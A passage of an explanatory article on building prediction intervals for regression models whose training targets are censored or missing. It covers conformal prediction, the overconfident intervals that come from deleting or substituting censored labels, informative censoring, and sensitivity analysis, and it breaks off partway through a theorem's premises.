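# Prediction intervals for regression models trained on censored and partially observed targets

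## What partially observed targets and prediction intervals are

A regression model predicts a number, its target, from the features of a case. It learns from the recorded features and targets of past cases, but for many targets the records are incomplete. Suppose researchers want to predict how long patients live after admission to hospital, and one patient is still alive when they close the data set 200 days after her admission. They know only that her survival time is more than 200 days, but the data set holds the number 200 where the survival time should be.

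That 200 is a censored label, meaning a training label that gives only a limit on the target. If T is the time from admission to death and C, the censoring time, is the time from admission to the day observation stops, the recorded value is min(T, C). *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) uses this hospital case, in which the record equals T for a patient who died before the day of the analysis and C for a patient who lived past it.

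A model trained on such data could return a single figure, say 14 months, but most people who have to act on it also need a range around it. Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, starts with a clinician who wants to tell a newly diagnosed patient how long they are likely to live, and points out that population averages leave out how much individuals differ. A prediction of 14 months with a plausible range of 12 to 16 calls for different plans than one with a range of 1 to 60.

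The range can also change which option looks better. *Quantifying sources of uncertainty in drug discovery predictions with probabilistic models* (Lazic and Williams, 2021) compares two hypothetical compounds by a blood marker of liver damage, where readings below 8 count as safe. Compound A has the better single prediction, so a team that saw only the best estimates would send it to trial. But its predictions spread widely, and 14% of them fall in the unsafe region (the caption to the same figure gives 18%), compared with 2% for compound B.

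### Kinds of partial observation

Partial records come in several forms, and the form determines which methods can use them.

| Kind | What the record gives | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Right-censoring | A value that the target exceeds | A tenant still lives in the flat on the day of a survey about length of stay |
| Left-censoring | A value that the target lies below | A child can already read when the school first tests her, and the question is at what age she learned |
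| Interval-censoring | Two values with the target between them | A smoke alarm works at the January check and fails the July one |
| Type I censoring (a form of right-censoring) | The earlier of T and C, and also C itself for every case | A factory stops a light-bulb test after 1,000 hours, so C is 1,000 hours for every bulb, including those that burned out |
| General right-censoring | The earlier of T and C, with a flag saying which it was | An office replaces some printers before they break; when one breaks first, nobody learns when the office would have replaced it |
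| Missing target | Nothing | A questionnaire gets lost in the post |

Most statistical work on censoring concerns the time until an event, such as death, machine failure, or a customer cancelling a subscription, an example that *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) mentions. Laboratory measurements can also be censored. An assay (a standardized laboratory test) tries a compound at a fixed range of concentrations. If the compound has no effect even at the highest one, the chemist learns only that the effective concentration is above it.

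In *Enhancing uncertainty quantification in drug discovery with censored regression labels*, Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues (2025) write y\* for the true result and z for the threshold, which may differ from one label to the next. A right-censored label is min(y\*, z) and a left-censored one is max(y\*, z). Of their 15 internal AstraZeneca assays, seven had roughly a third or more of their labels censored and two had none. The censored share was 63% in one test of whether a compound inhibits a liver enzyme and 42% in a test for a side effect on the heart, which had 67,687 labels.

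The direction of censoring depends on the scale. Chemists usually report potency as the negative logarithm of the effective concentration, so a right-censored measurement ("above the highest concentration") becomes a left-censored label ("below a certain potency"). A data set can also be censored at both ends. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* (2026) deals with instruments that report values only within a detection range, so readings pile up at both limits.

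Much of the later mathematics depends on the difference between Type I and general right-censoring. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Under Type I censoring, each case comes with its features, min(T, C) and C. Under general right-censoring, a flag for whether the event came first replaces C. When C is known for everyone, an analyst can select the cases that had, for example, at least three years of possible follow-up, whether or not the event happened in that time. This isn't possible without C, because a patient who died in month three might have been due to leave the study in month four or in year ten. C can vary between patients under Type I censoring. If a study has one closing date, patients who enroll on different dates have different values of C, and the analyst can calculate each one.

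*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) describes general right-censoring as the more common of the two, and *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) describes it as the usual situation in medical research. Learning about T from such records requires an assumption about why observation stopped, most often that C and T are independent among cases with the same features.

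Unlike a censored target, a missing target sets no limit on the true value. Analysts often fill in a plausible value, but Lazic and Williams object to then treating that value as if it had been measured. They also distinguish censoring from truncation, in which an unknown number of cases are entirely absent from the data. In their example, software counts an object in a microscope image as a cell only if it exceeds a minimum size, so small cells go unrecorded and the average size is wrong.

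Partly observed inputs are a separate problem. A patient's blood pressure may be missing from the features, or a feature may be a censored time, while the target is fully observed. The two problems have similar names and share some tools, but partly observed inputs do much less harm to the method described below than partly observed targets do.

### Prediction intervals and coverage

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the target of one new case with a stated probability. People often confuse it with a confidence interval, which describes the precision of an estimated average. Suppose 400 pumps of one model lasted 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months and a roughly bell-shaped spread. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 23.4 to 24.6 months. The 95% prediction interval for the next pump runs from about 12 to 36 months. With 40,000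 pumps, the confidence interval would shrink to about two days either side of the average, but the prediction interval would barely change, because individual pumps would differ as much as before.

In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three preregistered, randomized experiments and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the spread of individual outcomes. In an experiment described in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, compared with participants who saw 95% prediction intervals.

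Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true target. If α is the error rate that a user will accept, the usual aim is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X stands for the features of the new case, Y for its target and C(X) for the interval (this C has nothing to do with the censoring time). At α = 0.1 the aim is 90%. An interval whose real coverage is below the stated level is overconfident.

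The formula describes marginal coverage, which is an average over all possible cases. Conditional coverage is the coverage for cases with given features, and it can be very different. If nine patients in ten are routine and an interval covers 95% of those, it can cover only 45% of the rest and still reach 90% overall. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) filled in missing feature values with plausible ones and proved that marginal coverage still holds, whatever caused the values to be missing. Yet in their simulations with three features, some of them missing at random, coverage fell far below the target for cases that lacked the most informative feature. A patient in that group would get an interval labeled 90% with a much lower chance of being right. A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, but when features vary continuously, no method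 can guarantee it at every feature value with intervals of useful width without further assumptions about the data.

Much of the literature on survival times aims at a one-sided interval given by a lower predictive bound, a value L(X) that satisfies P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where T is the survival time. If a method gives a patient a 90% bound of 14 months, at least 90% of the bounds it produces are no higher than the true survival time. A bound of zero is always valid but is no use to a doctor, so researchers compare valid methods by how high their bounds are. Candès and colleagues argue that a low bound is useful to a decision-maker because it points to either a high-risk patient or a scarcity of similar patients in the data, and the patient deserves attention in both cases. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* argues that two-sided intervals are more useful for medical decisions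 than a lower bound alone.

### Split conformal prediction

One could read an interval straight off a fitted model, by taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the distribution it predicts. The coverage would then be only as good as the model. Conformal prediction sets the width from the model's errors on held-out data instead. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the simplest version, split conformal prediction, which works like this when every target is fully observed:

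1. Divide the past cases into two parts, and fit the model on the first part only.
2. Use the model to predict the target of each of the n cases in the second part, the calibration set, and compute the size of each error, |Y − prediction|.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

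The held-out part matters because a model tends to fit its training cases too closely. Errors on those cases would be too small, which would make q too small.

For example, nine calibration pumps all ran until they failed, and the target coverage is 80%. The sorted errors, in months, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. The rank is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, so q is the eighth error, 4.5. If the model predicts 20 months for a new pump, the interval runs from 15.5 to 24.5 months.

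The guarantee comes from counting the possible ranks of the new pump's unknown error among all ten errors. If the ten pumps are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the test point as having no special status among the calibration data. The new error is at most 4.5 exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has an 8 in 10 chance. Eight of the nine calibration errors, or 89%, also lie within 4.5, but that figure overstates the interval's coverage because those same errors set its width.

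The argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model's large errors increase q and widen the intervals, but coverage stays at the intended level. The argument does depend on exchangeability, which holds when all the cases are independent draws from one population and can fail if the new pumps come from a different factory.

A small calibration set limits the coverage that a finite interval can guarantee. At 90% the rank for nine errors is 9, so q is the largest error, 7.2. At 95% the rank is 10, but there are only nine errors. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls such a pair of sample size and error rate infeasible, and the only interval with the guarantee is then infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration cases.

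The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set can be lower. With nine errors and no ties, about one calibration set in five yields an interval whose real coverage is below 70%. Coverage varies less as the calibration set grows. Some methods therefore aim for a stricter guarantee. Davidov and colleagues require that, with high probability, the bound reach its stated coverage given the data set actually collected.

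The intervals in the pump example all have the same width, which is a poor fit if some pumps are much harder to predict than others. The same four steps work with other measures of error, or scores. Dividing each error by the model's own estimate of the noise for that case gives wider intervals where the noise is larger. For a lower predictive bound, the natural score is the prediction minus the true value, which is large only when the model predicted too long a life. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, though the marginal guarantee holds for any score.

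### Where a censored target breaks the procedure

Step 2 requires the true target of every calibration case, but not complete features. For example, *PRESCCO* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction intervals for outcomes such as a cognitive test score in patients with Huntington disease, an inherited brain disorder. One feature was the time until a later disease event, which was right-censored for 77.2% of the patients, most of whom left the study before the event. But the study had recorded every patient's outcome, so the researchers could compute every error from observed data, and the marginal guarantee still held. In simulations, however, the half-length of the conformal intervals varied four to thirty times as much as that of the researchers' own method.

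When a target is censored, the model's exact error is unknown. Suppose the model predicted that one calibration pump would fail after 20 months, but a maintenance crew removed it, still working, after 14. If the pump had stayed in place, it might have failed at month 20, for an error of zero, or at month 50, for an error of 30 months. The recorded gap of 6 months is the time between the removal and the predicted failure, so including it in the sorted list gives a q that doesn't describe errors in predicted failure time.

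Leaving the pump out does not help much. Pumps that fail early are more likely to fail before anyone removes them, so the calibration set would contain too many short-lived pumps. Davidov and colleagues note the same pattern in survival data, where patients with observed deaths generally had shorter survival times than the whole population. The remaining cases are no longer exchangeable with the new case, so the counting argument no longer applies.

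A censored case can still show whether an interval missed. If the crew had removed that pump at month 30, still working, the prediction's error would be at least 10 months, so the interval from 15.5 to 24.5 would have missed. Mao's method uses the fact that follow-up can settle whether an interval covers the target before the target itself is known. Most methods account for the unsettled cases by weighting the settled ones, which requires estimating how likely each case was to stay under observation long enough to be settled.

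## How ignoring censoring produces overconfident intervals

Estimating those weights takes extra work, so many analysts take one of two shortcuts. Deletion drops the censored rows. Substitution treats the recorded limit as the true value, so the pump that a crew removed in working order after 14 months counts as having failed at 14 months. Pearce, Jeong and colleagues (2022) warn in *Censored Quantile Regression Neural Networks for Distribution-Free Survival Analysis* that both shortcuts generally bias estimates of quantiles, the percentiles that form the ends of an interval.

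### One population under both shortcuts

Suppose the lifetimes T of a type of machine follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years, so the chance that a machine lasts more than t years is e^(−t/10). Owners also scrap machines for reasons unrelated to their condition. The time C until scrapping is independent of T and also exponential with a mean of 10 years. Failure and scrapping are equally likely to come first, so half the machines have censored records.

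Under substitution, the analyst studies min(T, C). This exceeds t only when both T and C do, which has probability

e^(−t/10) × e^(−t/10) = e^(−t/5).

That is an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 years.

Under deletion, the analyst keeps a lifetime only if the machine failed before its owner scrapped it. A machine due to fail at time t has a chance of e^(−t/10) of reaching that point unscrapped, so long lifetimes drop out more often than short ones. Multiplying the density of T by this chance, and dividing by the half of the machines that remain, gives

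(1/10) e^(−t/10) × e^(−t/10) ÷ (1/2) = (1/5) e^(−t/5).

This is the same exponential distribution with a mean of 5 years. The two shortcuts agree here because failure and scrapping both happen at constant rates, but in general they give different wrong answers. More data wouldn't correct either one, because the estimate would still converge to 5 years.

A share p of exponential lifetimes fall below −m ln(1 − p), where m is the mean. Using m = 5 when the true mean is 10 makes both ends of every interval half what they should be.

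| Stated 90% range | From either shortcut (years) | Real coverage | Correct range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided interval | 0.26 to 15.0 | 75% | 0.51 to 30.0 |
| Lower bound only | 0.53 | 95% | 1.05 |
| Upper bound only | 11.5 | 68% | 23.0 |

The 75% comes from the true distribution, which gives e^(−0.026) − e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.975 − 0.224 ≈ 0.75. Nearly all of the misses are machines that last longer than the interval's upper limit.

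### Why an ordinary test passes the wrong interval

An analyst would normally check the interval on held-out machines whose failure times are known. But these lifetimes were selected in the same way as the training data, so they are also exponential with a mean of 5, and the interval from 0.26 to 15.0 covers 90% of them.

The correct interval gets the same score, because 9.75% of machines with observed failures fail before 0.51 years and 0.25% last beyond 30.0 years, which leaves exactly 90% inside. So the test can't be used to distinguish an interval with 90% coverage from one with 75%. Scoring every recorded time as a lifetime also gives the two intervals equal scores. Tests that use the censored machines properly can separate them, but require assumptions about why observation stopped.

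Some published work checks coverage only on uncensored cases. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* includes an application to 4,217 women with an aggressive form of breast cancer, 65% of whom had censored survival times. It reports that, over 100 random splits of the patients, its 90% intervals reached 90% coverage, counting only test patients whose deaths were on record. The check also used intervals built from the uncensored training patients without weighting, whereas the method the paper recommends for new patients weights for censoring. The paper explains that it used this check because the true survival times of the other patients are unknown. But the 90% is weak evidence about the intervals a new patient would receive, since badly wrong intervals can also reach 90% on this check.

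### The error has a direction

Right-censoring makes recorded times too short, so in the machine example the two shortcuts lower both ends of the interval. The lower bound is safer than its stated level, since 95% of machines last longer than 0.53 years, but it is half as high as it could be. The upper bound is overconfident, since 32% of machines outlive a limit that only 10% should.

The damage grows with the share of censored records. If removal happens at a constant rate and censors a share s of the machines, every end of the interval shrinks by the factor 1 − s. The real coverage of ranges labeled 90% is then:

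| Censored share | Lower bound | Two-sided interval | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 87% | 84% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| 80% | 98% | 44% | 37% |

Candès and colleagues use the same kind of population to show that a lower bound from substitution can be arbitrarily far below the best one.

Under substitution, the lower bound is safe even if lifetimes aren't exponential. Because min(T, C) is never greater than T, at least 90% of true lifetimes exceed any value that 90% of recorded times exceed. This holds even under informative censoring, for instance when the sickest patients drop out. How far the bound falls below the true 10th percentile depends on how much censoring happens early. If every machine had the same censoring time of 6.9 years, half the records would still be censored, but the bound would be exactly right, because no censoring would happen before the true 10th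 percentile of 1.05 years.

Deleting censored cases offers no such protection. Davidov and colleagues warn that calibrating on uncensored cases without weights may invalidate even a lower bound. Uncensored cases tend to have shorter lives, but deletion can also change the mix of cases enough to outweigh this. Suppose half of all pumps work in corrosive water and last 2 years on average, while the other half work in clean water and last 10, with exponential lifetimes in both groups. Nine in ten of the corrosive-water pumps leave the study as it begins, and researchers follow all the remaining pumps until they fail. After deletion, only one pump in eleven comes from corrosive water. A single 90% lower bound set from the remaining data is about 0.80 years, but only about 80% of all pumps last that long.

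The shortcuts can also give different results when every record has the same cut-off. *T-SCI* (2021), which adapts conformal prediction to survival models, briefly compares the averages they produce when all values above a constant are clipped. Both shortcuts make the average too low, and deletion also wastes data. In the machine example, with the cut-off at 6.9 years, the average lifetime is 5.0 years under substitution and 3.1 under deletion, while the true average is 10. Taking percentiles directly from the data gives a 90% interval of 0.51 to 6.9 years under substitution and 0.25 to 6.4 under deletion. Each interval covers only 45% of all machines but 90% of those with observed failures, so both pass the ordinary test.

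### Detection limits reverse the direction

With left-censoring, the recorded value is at or above the true value. Pearce and colleagues point out that negating every label turns left-censored data into right-censored data. All the results above therefore hold with the bounds swapped, so the upper bound becomes cautious and the lower bound becomes overconfident.

If potency scores, on the negative logarithmic scale that chemists use, are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the assay can't measure anything below 5, half the compounds have censored labels. Deleting those compounds raises the 90% upper bound from 6.28 to 6.64, which is slightly too cautious, and the 90% lower bound from 3.72 to 5.13, which only 45% of compounds exceed. Substituting the detection limit for the censored labels gives the correct upper bound but a lower bound of 5, which half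 the compounds don't reach.

Such limits are common in laboratory work. *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* lists drug-concentration assays, binding measurements, solubility measurements near saturation and toxicity tests. Analysts sometimes enter half the detection limit instead of the limit itself, according to *Modeling observations with a detection limit using a truncated normal distribution*. This still gives every reading below the limit the same value, so the data have no spread where the true values may vary widely.

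Researchers still delete censored labels. Sultan, Rausch-Dupont and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers for molecular property prediction*, tested neural networks on several drug-related measurements. In a data set on how quickly human liver preparations clear compounds, about 27% of the labels had the same value near the bottom of the range. The researchers identified these labels as censored and removed them before evaluation to reduce noise. The accuracy they report for this data set therefore describes compounds that the liver clears fast enough to measure. Drug developers usually want slow clearance, so the deleted compounds probably included many of the attractive ones.

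### Measured losses of coverage

Measuring the loss directly requires data whose true values are known beyond the limit. In *Efficient Gaussian Process Modeling for Large Replicated and Censored Data*, Zhang, Kang and Li (2026) simulated such data with a standard formula for the flow of water through a borehole. They generated 3,993 noisy readings, censored everything above the 80th percentile, and trained several models to give 95% intervals. They compared these intervals with 390 uncensored test readings. The models included a linear regression and a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates its own uncertainty from how close a new case lies to the training data.

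| Model | Treatment of censored labels | Coverage below the limit | Coverage above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | None censored | 95% | 88% |
| Linear regression | Substitution | 97% | 10% |
| Linear regression | Deletion | 92% | 12% |
| Gaussian process | None censored | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian process | Substitution | 89% | 3% |
| Gaussian process | Deletion | 89% | 13% |

An ordinary test would measure only the coverage in the column for readings below the limit, where the intervals from linear regression with substitution look slightly too wide, with 97% coverage. If a fifth of new cases lie above the limit, as in the training data, the method's overall coverage is about 80%. Deletion made the Gaussian process's intervals about twice as wide in the region that lost data as elsewhere, but they were centered so far from the truth that they still missed 87% of the readings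 there.

The paper's Gaussian processes, which treat each censored label as a bound instead of an exact value, had much smaller errors above the limit, but their intervals still covered only 14% to 32% of the readings there. Accounting for censoring is therefore not enough to make intervals reliable where the data contain no exact values.

Zhang and colleagues also used industrial data with 46% of the readings censored. Because the true values above the limit were unknown, they could calculate coverage only on uncensored test cases. At a stated 95%, models trained with substitution covered 71% to 79% of those cases, compared with 96% to 97% for the researchers' own models, so the ordinary test did reveal a problem here. Some of the shortfall may come from the models themselves. One of them, a decision-tree method named XGBoost, had covered only 79% of the borehole readings below the limit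 even with no censoring.

Svensson and colleagues trained each model on AstraZeneca's assays with and without the censored labels, then scored both versions on the same test sets, which included censored results. They concluded that the censored labels are essential for reliable uncertainty estimates when about a third or more of the labels are censored. Their main score combined accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it can't be used to calculate how much coverage was lost.

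### Which end the decision uses

The harm a shortcut does depends on which end of the interval someone acts on. Suppose the maker of the machines wants a warranty that no more than one machine in ten will claim on. It needs the lower bound, and the shortcut leads it to offer about six months when it could offer a year. Customers get a worse deal, but claims stay within the maker's limit. If the maker instead promises to stock spare parts until nine machines in ten have failed, it needs the upper bound. The shortcut would lead it to stop stocking parts after 11.5 years, with almost a third of the machines still running.

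In drug discovery, whether deleting censored labels leads to overly cautious or overly optimistic decisions can depend on the assay. In AstraZeneca's test for a side effect on the heart, many labels lie below a limit, and developers want low readings. A chemist judging whether a compound is safe looks at the upper end of the prediction interval. Deletion tends to raise that end, so the likely error is rejecting a harmless compound. In one assay of potency against a drug's intended target, 43% of the labels lie below a limit and developers want high readings, so the chemist looks at the lower end. Deletion tends to raise that end too, which can make a weak compound look reliably strong.

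A shop needs a high percentile of demand to decide how much to order, but its sales equal demand only while stock lasts, so a day on which the shelf empties gives a right-censored record of demand. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing, towards an enhanced demand planning* (2024) shows what happens when a standard forecasting method treats sales as demand. In its case study on retail data, the forecasts matched true demand for the first five weeks, while stock exceeded demand, but began to drift away from it after the first stockout. Low forecasts lead to small orders, which cause more stockouts and still lower recorded sales. This spiral began at a target service level of only 70%. In a simulated ordering policy in *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024), a model that accounted for the censoring led to fewer lost sales and less money tied up in stock.

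## What censored data can and cannot reveal

A model that accounts for censoring needs a rule for what happens after observation stops. Most use the same one, conditionally independent censoring. It holds if, among cases with the same features X, the censoring time C gives no information about the target T:

P(T > t and C > c | X = x) = P(T > t | X = x) × P(C > c | X = x)

for all t, c and x. When a patient leaves a study in month six, the analyst can then use similar patients who stayed longer to estimate what happened to her. Without the assumption, there is no reason to think that those who stayed resemble her. Statisticians call censoring that breaks the assumption informative.

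### Why observation stops

Candès and colleagues describe the assumption as strong but widely used. How believable it is depends on what ended the observation.

The closing date of a study is the easiest case because C then depends only on when a patient enrolled, which usually has little to do with how long she will live. If hospitals join a trial at different dates and treat different kinds of patients, the analyst can add the hospital to the features. The assumption can still fail if a new treatment appears midway, because late enrollees have shorter censoring times and may also get the new treatment. In *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, Slud and Rubinstein (1983) found that a tendency for high-risk patients to enroll late caused noticeable bias only when the trend was strong and the censoring heavy.

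Dropout because of side effects is harder to judge. Suppose frail patients tolerate a drug badly, leave the trial and die sooner. The assumption holds if the features include frailty and frailty fully explains the link between dropout and death. But if side effects are an early sign of decline, features recorded at enrollment won't capture them. Although Mao's method uses each patient's history of relapses or hospital stays, it assumes that C is independent of that history given the features at enrollment. That assumption fails if patients withdraw because of a relapse, even though the relapse is recorded.

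Leaving out a feature that affects both survival and censoring can badly bias the estimated survival curve. Slud and Rubinstein calculated the effect of pooling five equally common risk groups whose death rates range from 1 to 5. If the high-risk groups also leave the study faster, so that about two-thirds of the records are censored, the standard survival curve is at 31% when true survival is 20%. If the high-risk groups leave more slowly, the curve is at 9% instead.

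Some hospitals send dying patients home for their last days, and the record stops at discharge, which violates the assumption of independent censoring. An analyst who assumes independence treats these patients like those still on the ward, many of whom will recover, and so overestimates survival. The resulting lower predictive bound on survival time can be too high, which is more dangerous than a bound that is too low.

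Censoring can depend on failure time in machines too. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, calls independence clearly unreasonable for preventive maintenance, because the crew probably knows something about a component's condition and removes it to avoid a failure. For example, a crew may have removed a pump in month 14 because it was making a noise.

Detection limits are usually less troubling. If a laboratory tests every compound up to the same concentration, C is constant and carries no information. The assumption becomes doubtful if chemists choose a different range for compounds they expect to be weak, using knowledge that isn't in the model's features.

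### Why the records cannot test the assumption

Under general right-censoring, nobody can check from the data whether event and censoring times are independent. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* for animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential survival time for each cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only risk, and the experimenter sees only the earliest. Censored data have the same structure, because the record holds only the earlier of the event and censoring times.

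Tsiatis showed that a model with independent potential times of death from each cause can exactly reproduce any set of records of age and cause of death, however the true times depend on each other. To build this model, one treats the rate at which surviving animals die of a given cause at each age as the rate they would face if that cause acted alone. The model then predicts the same number of deaths from each cause at each age as the true one.

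A good fit is not evidence of independence, because some independent model always fits the data perfectly. Tsiatis remarked that researchers who had assumed independence often expressed satisfaction with how well their calculated death patterns matched the data.

The survival estimates can still be badly wrong. In Tsiatis's example, the chance of escaping cause 1 until t₁ and cause 2 until t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − θt₁t₂), where θ controls the dependence. If cause 1 were the only risk, the true chance of escaping it for 10 time units would be e^(−1), or 37%. With θ = 0.02, an analyst who assumes independence gets an estimate that converges to exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²) as the number of animals grows. At t = 10, that is 14%.

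Under Type I censoring, the analyst knows the censoring time C for everyone, and so can partly check whether C is independent of survival time given the features. If a study closed in 2025, patients who enrolled in 2019 and in 2022 could each be followed for three years. If independence holds, the share of patients with the same features who died within three years should be the same in both groups. A new treatment introduced in 2022 might show up as a difference. The check covers only the length of follow-up that both groups share, so it can't detect a link between C and what happens after C.

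Features can help if the analyst also assumes how they affect survival. For two common families of survival model, *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which features remove the non-identifiability that Tsiatis proved. The analyst then relies on the form of the model instead of assuming independent censoring.

### The range that the data allow

Even without any assumption about C, the data limit the possible distributions of T. Lindqvist gives the bounds, which Peterson derived in 1976. The share of cases with T ≤ t is at least the share with an observed event by t, and at most the share whose observation has ended by t for any reason.

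The machines in the previous section have independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes and scrapping times, each with a mean of 10 years. After ten years, 43% have failed on record, owners have scrapped another 43%, and 14% are still running. The only unknown is whether the scrapped machines would have lasted ten years. The chance of lasting that long is 0.14 if none of them would have and 0.57 if all of them would have. Assuming independence gives 0.37, which is correct here only because the example makes lifetimes and scrapping times independent.

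Even when the analyst knows the shape of the lifetime distribution, censored data may not determine its mean. Lindqvist works through an example from Bedford and Meilijson in which the analyst knows that lifetimes are exponential, and events and censoring both happen at constant rates, as they do for the machines. By the same reasoning, the machines' mean lifetime could be anything from just above 5 years up to 10. Assuming that censoring is independent of lifetime gives 10, the most optimistic value.

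### Sensitivity analysis

The extreme cases are often implausible, since few owners scrap every machine just before it would fail. A sensitivity analysis instead sets a limit on how strong the dependence between censoring and failure time could be, and recalculates the answer for strengths up to that limit.

Slud and Rubinstein describe the dependence by a ratio, ρ. Among units that would still be working at time t, it compares the failure rate of those censored before t with the rate of those not yet censored. A ratio of 1 gives the usual estimate under independence, and a ratio above 1 means that censoring tends to remove units that are about to fail. No data set can supply ρ, but an engineer may be willing to say that a scrapped machine would have failed at most twice as fast as one still in use. For the machines, with ρ constant over time, the results are:

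| Failure rate after scrapping, relative to machines still in use | Chance of lasting 10 years | 90% lower bound (years) | 90% upper bound (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (would never fail) | 0.57 | 1.12 | None |
| Half | 0.45 | 1.08 | 38.0 |
| Equal (independence) | 0.37 | 1.05 | 23.0 |
| Double | 0.27 | 1.01 | 16.4 |
| Unlimited (would fail at once) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 11.5 |

The lower bound hardly moves when the ratio doubles or halves, because owners scrap fewer than one machine in ten before that point. The upper bound moves by many years, because owners have scrapped almost half of the machines by then. Moderate dependence can therefore make one end of an interval badly wrong while barely affecting the other. The lower bound is safer only when little censoring happens early. If a ward discharges dying patients in their first week, for example, the lower bound becomes unreliable.

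In the bottom row of the table, the 1.05-year bound calculated by assuming independence would hold for only 81% of the machines instead of 90%.

Slud and Rubinstein also applied the method to 167 men from a prostate-cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes. Death from a heart attack was the event, and death from a stroke or a blood clot in the lung counted as censoring. Assuming independence, they estimated that 31% of the men would avoid death from a heart attack for 51 months. Peterson's bounds ran from 17% to 43%, and ratios between one half and two gave 26% to 36%. Adding eight patient features left the estimate at 31%, which suggests that those features don't create much dependence but doesn't rule out dependence they don't capture.

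Other researchers describe the dependence with a copula, a function that links two quantities without restricting the distribution of either. Lindqvist reports a proof by Zheng and Klein that the data determine the distribution of T once the copula is known. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) estimates a median survival time of 27.17 months for patients with distant-stage cancer, 1.25 months shorter than the estimate that assumes independence. A different copula could have given a different estimate. *The C-index illusion* (2026) treats the strength of the dependence as unknown and measures it with Kendall's tau, which describes how closely two quantities rank cases in the same order. It recomputes two performance scores of a survival model as tau rises from 0 to 0.75.

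Dependent censoring also affects which model looks best. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, let each censored person's event happen at any time after censoring and calculated the range of possible differences in error between models. A censored person widens this range only if the models' predictions for that person differ, since identical predictions have the same error whenever the event happens. They then tested whether the ranking obtained by assuming independent censoring held for all these possible event times. It held in one of three applications, mortgage prepayment, where little of the data was censored.

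### Intervals under informative censoring

Most conformal methods for survival times assume that survival and censoring times are independent given the covariates. Doubly robust methods need this assumption too. Mao's method, for instance, stays approximately valid if either the censoring model or the outcome model is accurate, but both models rely on the assumption, so both can be wrong if dying patients leave the study early.

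One way around this is to require coverage whatever the true values are, provided they fit the records. *Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* (Liu, de Paula and Tamer, 2026) builds conformal sets with this property for targets known only to lie in a range, and treats a right-censored value as a range with no upper end. The sets need no assumption about why censoring happened, but they are wider as a result. In the machine example, half the lifetimes could be arbitrarily long, so no finite upper bound is valid at 90%. At that level, a finite upper bound exists only if fewer than one case in ten is censored. The best lower bound in the example is 0.53 years, the same as substitution gives.

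Candès and colleagues offer a compromise for studies where observation can end because the study closes or the patient is lost to follow-up. The closing date is known for every patient, including those who died. They assume only that, given the features, this date is independent of both survival and loss to follow-up. Loss to follow-up may depend on survival in any way. Their method gives a lower bound on the time of death or loss to follow-up, whichever comes first. This is also a lower bound on the time of death, but the same reasoning gives no upper bound. The method corrects for the closing date but is conservative about dropout, so it works best when few patients drop out early.

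Outside information can reveal more than the observed data alone. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) studies targets that are missing altogether, for reasons related to their value. It uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the target given the features but may affect whether the target is recorded. In its example, a survey offers HIV tests, and the instrument is the interviewer, who may affect whether people agree to a test but not whether they have HIV.

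Suppose instead that the test measures a number, and one interviewer persuades 95% of people. The people assigned to that interviewer are like everyone else with the same features, so 95% of the distribution is observed and an interval with 90% coverage is possible. Interviewers who persuade different kinds of people can also reveal different parts of the distribution. Lee and colleagues define an identification index that measures how much of the distribution all the interviewers reveal together. If the index is below the target coverage, every method that is valid without further assumptions gives intervals of infinite average width. A similar instrument for censoring might be how persistently different clinics trace patients who stop attending, provided that clinics don't otherwise affect survival.

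### What independence alone can guarantee

Suppose now that conditional independence does hold. One might expect that a conformal method could then improve on substitution without knowing anything else. Candès and colleagues proved that it can't. Their theorem has three premises:

1. The method receives X, C and min(T, C) for each past case, and returns a lower bound L(X) for a new one.
2. The features vary continuously, so no two cases have exactly the same values.
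3. The bound is valid, meaning P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution in which T and C are independent given X.

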